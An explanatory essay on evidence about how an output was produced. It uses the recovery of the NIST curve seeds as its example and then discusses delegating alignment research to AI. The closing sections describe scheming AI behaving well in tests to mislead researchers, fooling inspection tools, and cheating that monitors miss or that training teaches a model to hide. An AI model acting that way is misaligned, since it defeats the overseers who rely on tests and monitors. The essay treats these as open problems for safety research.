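Evidence about how someone chose an output can show that nobody steered towards a rare flaw, even one that no examiner has thought of. A flaw that is common among the possible outputs could still turn up by chance. For 25 years, cryptographers had no such evidence about a few numbers used to protect much of the internet's traffic.

### Seeds without an explanation

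In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The most widely used ones are equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + *b*, with arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Websites use one of them, P-256, to prove their identity to browsers. The numbers that determine *b* came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks codes. If the agency had just announced a value for *b*, people would have wondered whether it had picked one with a weakness only it knew about.

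The procedure therefore starts from a seed, an arbitrary 160-bit number, and puts it through a hash function whose result determines *b*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody could realistically start from a weak *b* and work back to a seed. The official term for curves made this way is "verifiably at random", as quoted by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who offered a bounty in 2023 for the origin of the seeds.

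That term is too strong, because whoever supplies the seed can try many seeds and choose among them. Suppose the NSA knew of a secret weakness in one valid curve out of every 2^*k*. It would need to try about 2^*k* valid curves to find a weak one, or about a trillion if *k* is 40. The chosen seed would look as random as any other, and its curve would pass every published test. So the suspicion was that the curve had been selected with *k* hidden bits, in addition to the bits needed to pass the tests.

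*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes the situation similarly. A central authority generates a curve and supporting data, such as a seed, and the public accepts any curve that passes an acceptability test. The paper estimates how much effort sabotage would take under different tests, but doesn't try to establish which standards have actually been sabotaged.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA gave no explanation for the seeds. The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter added. The colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details, and Solinas died in 2023. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that the lack of an answer made some people sceptical and reduced trust in the curves.

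### Started from the clock

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to find out how the seeds were produced, and gave it no hints. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Claude disregarded the joke and guessed that the original program had used a random number generator typical of the 1990s. It then compared 34 possible combinations of such generators with the published seeds.

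In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero. This had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by luck, and it is characteristic of a generator in C's standard library. Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran the generator backwards to recover ten starting numbers, all of which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. The investigation took less than half an hour.

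Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result for the curves over prime fields by writing his own version of the procedure. It starts the generator from the current time in seconds, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejects candidates that don't give a valid curve. His log gives the origin of the five main curves:

| Curve | Generator started | Position of its seed among all candidates | Position among valid seeds |
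|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997 | 139th | 1st |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997 | 1,136th | 1st |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997 | 1,842nd | 2nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997 | 2,688th | 1st |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998 | 7,026th | 4th |

This can hardly be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and none of these seeds lies beyond the 7,026th candidate. Within those limits, the procedure can produce at most about 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. An unrelated seed would have a chance of about 2⁻¹²¹ of being among them.

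Valsorda therefore didn't have to trust Claude or the NSA, because a short program can check the explanation that had eluded people for decades. That is a far stronger check on the evidence about the process than anyone had on the curves themselves.

### What the clock rules out

The log also shows how many bits the validity tests required. The six runs behind the prime-field curves, including one for a separate group of curves, tested 21,753 candidates and found 21 valid ones. That is about one in a thousand, or 10 bits. While the origin of the seeds was unknown, a suspicious person could attribute the other 150 bits of a 160-bit seed to whoever chose it.

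Valsorda calculated how much freedom the NSA would still have had, using generous assumptions. If it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first 16 valid curves after it, it had about a billion options, or just under 30 bits. A choice among the 34 combinations that Claude tested would add another 5 bits.

The most specific attack that people worried about would have needed much more freedom than this. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a technique that could have used 70 bits of freedom in the seed to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules this out, because the NSA would have been about 40 bits short, or a factor of about a trillion.

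Finding Solinas's joke would have been less reassuring, because there are far more than a billion possible jokes of that length, and an engineer could have tried them until one gave a weak curve.

A more common weakness is still possible in principle. If one valid curve in a million had a secret flaw, the NSA could have used 20 bits of selection to find one, trying a million starting times and publishing the one that worked. The seeds would still match the clock. But at a thousand candidates for each valid curve, the NSA would have had to go through about a billion candidates, using calculations that were state of the art in 1997. The flaw would also have had to escape 25 years of study by outside experts. Valsorda is convinced by a 2015 argument from Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who considered it implausible that the NSA had selected a seed to exploit a weakness that researchers had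 missed for so long.

The procedure also skipped about half of the valid seeds, and nobody knows why. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have returned the wrong answer half the time, or that checking a seed used up some of the generator's output. According to Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA*, Anthropic thinks malicious selection is implausible here too. One reason to agree is that choosing the second valid seed for P-256 instead of the first amounts to one bit of selection, which would help a saboteur only if a large share of all valid curves were weak.

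According to Infobae, the choices that remain unexplained include the seed of a curve called B-163 and the base points (the fixed points where calculations start) of four of the main curves. Even a complete account of how the curves were chosen couldn't prove that they are secure, because a weakness shared by all elliptic curves would be there however honestly someone had picked one.

### Judging the author as well as the work

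Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, draws a general distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation that applies here, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can examine the book (output-focused) or the professors who wrote it and how they worked (process-focused). Most people do some of both, but someone who can't follow the equations has to rely mainly on what they know about the professors.

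Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could safely take over research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or with formal methods. He worries more about conceptual research, such as arguments about what future systems will be like, where experts can only think and argue, and often never agree. Evidence about how an output was produced becomes more important when the output is harder to evaluate.

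For an AI, Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalization. Researchers observe how the system behaves on tasks where they can check its work well and try to predict how it will behave where they can't. They can run experiments on its behaviour or try to understand its internal workings. They could also train an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob, so closely that people can rely on it to act as Bob would. Carlsmith considers it very much an open question whether that would work.

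Evidence about how a work was produced can go into the same odds formula as the result of a check. Suppose 90% of honest authors keep detailed notes of their failed attempts and only 10% of dishonest ones do. Seeing such notes multiplies the odds of honesty by nine, which is about 3.2 bits of evidence. Those bits add to the bits from checking the work only if dishonest authors who can fool the checker are no better at faking notes than other dishonest authors. This condition may not hold, because a clever author might be good at both.

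### Would the count condemn human research too?

Carlsmith aims for an AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He takes the idea from Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which proposes building a system that helps find better alignment techniques instead of solving the whole problem in advance. In the comments on LessWrong, a sceptic objected that developers who optimize for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer will also reward proposals that fool the reviewer.

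Another participant illustrated the worry with numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ texts of 10,000 binary digits look like promising alignment proposals, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picks a promising text at random will pick a correct one once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average. It needs 100 more bits of selection for correctness, which further selection for looking good can't provide.

More careful reviewers would help, but under the same participant's invented figures they don't help enough:

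| How long the reviewer spends | Proposals that persuade | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A quick judgement during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 200 |
| A day of an expert's time | 2²⁵⁰ | 150 |
| A month | 2²⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 50 |

The sceptic argued that such gaps should generally be expected, because only a small fraction of all possible ten-page documents that look good are also good. Each complicated extra requirement shrinks the set exponentially. In this sense, it is much easier to write a proposal that tricks people than a correct one.

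A defender of Leike's approach replied that the argument "applies just as easily to a human as to a model". The count doesn't depend on who wrote the document, so by the same reasoning almost everything human researchers write to persuade one another should be wrong too. The defender thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true", and that it would be more useful to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic people than to count documents.

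The sceptic answered that people have more to go on than the finished document. Someone who writes their own proposal has access to the thinking behind it and "can get a ton of bits from that". People who explain their thinking well can pass some of this evidence on to others, since it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. The sceptic thought this would work much less well for an AI. If an AI's thinking is very different from ours, it may find it easier to invent reasoning that humans can follow than to actually reason that way.

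On this answer, human research can still be trusted, but the count alone is not enough to reject a proposal. If knowledge of the author can supply 100 bits, how much to trust a particular document no longer depends only on the proportion of persuasive documents that are wrong. Like the argument about random plans, the count applies only if the author picks more or less at random from everything that would persuade. The sceptic's first objection, about training on reviewers' approval, is stronger because it identifies a process that would favour persuasive errors.

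Another commenter made a similar point about motives. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but probably no one selected them to look safe while being unsafe. When we evaluate them, "we're implicitly relying on the alignment of the human". This helps explain why a weak check can be enough for a colleague's work but not for the same text from an AI. Another suggestion was to train AI systems to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for reviewers' approval, which should make their mistakes more like ours.

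The defender and the sceptic eventually agreed on where they differed. The defender thought that whether people can safely delegate alignment research depends on how well they can evaluate it, and that it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluating the work is easier than doing it only for an almost perfect evaluator. They also disagreed about cryptography. One side thought it was plain that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. The other guessed that inventing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognize good ciphers, and added that nobody can yet prove AES secure.

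Nobody in the thread estimated how many bits a person gets from access to their own thinking. The curve seeds are a reason to be cautious about relying on that access, because Solinas had been closer to the process than almost anyone and his account of it was still wrong. There is no reason to think he was lying. People probably know more about whether they were trying to deceive someone than about how they arrived at a result. A reader of an alignment proposal needs to know both, because an honest author can still be mistaken.

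### When the process is an AI

The evidence about the seeds was strong because the process was a short program that anyone could rerun, and nothing in it favored particular curves. A developer could try to copy this by publishing a model, its instructions and the random numbers it used, so that others could regenerate an answer. That would show that no person had picked the answer out of a thousand others. It would reveal very little about why the model produced that answer rather than another, because that depends on billions of parameters that nobody can read like a program.

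Consensus sampling and certified random numbers avoid this problem because they rely on facts about the process that people can know without understanding the model. But they need access to the models' probabilities or control over the draw, and a user who only receives an answer has neither.

Behavioural evidence is easier to collect, but it takes many trials. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar situations. The tests can't show much about rarer misbehaviour, or about an AI that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

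Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a colleague is sincerely trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. He is especially concerned about scheming, by which he means an AI seeking power in ways its developers don't want. A scheming AI could behave well in experiments to mislead researchers. If it could also manipulate its own internal states, it might fool tools that inspect them.

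Monitors miss some cheating even when the AI isn't scheming, so the UK's AI Security Institute treats its cheating figures as lower bounds. If a monitor misses one cheat in four and never raises a false alarm, a clean report from it provides 2 bits of evidence that the run was honest. That is useful when one run in a hundred is a cheat, because only about one in 400 of the runs that pass will be. But 2 bits would make almost no difference in the alignment example, where 100 bits are missing, and a clean report could provide close to zero bits if training has taught the model to hide its cheating from the monitor.
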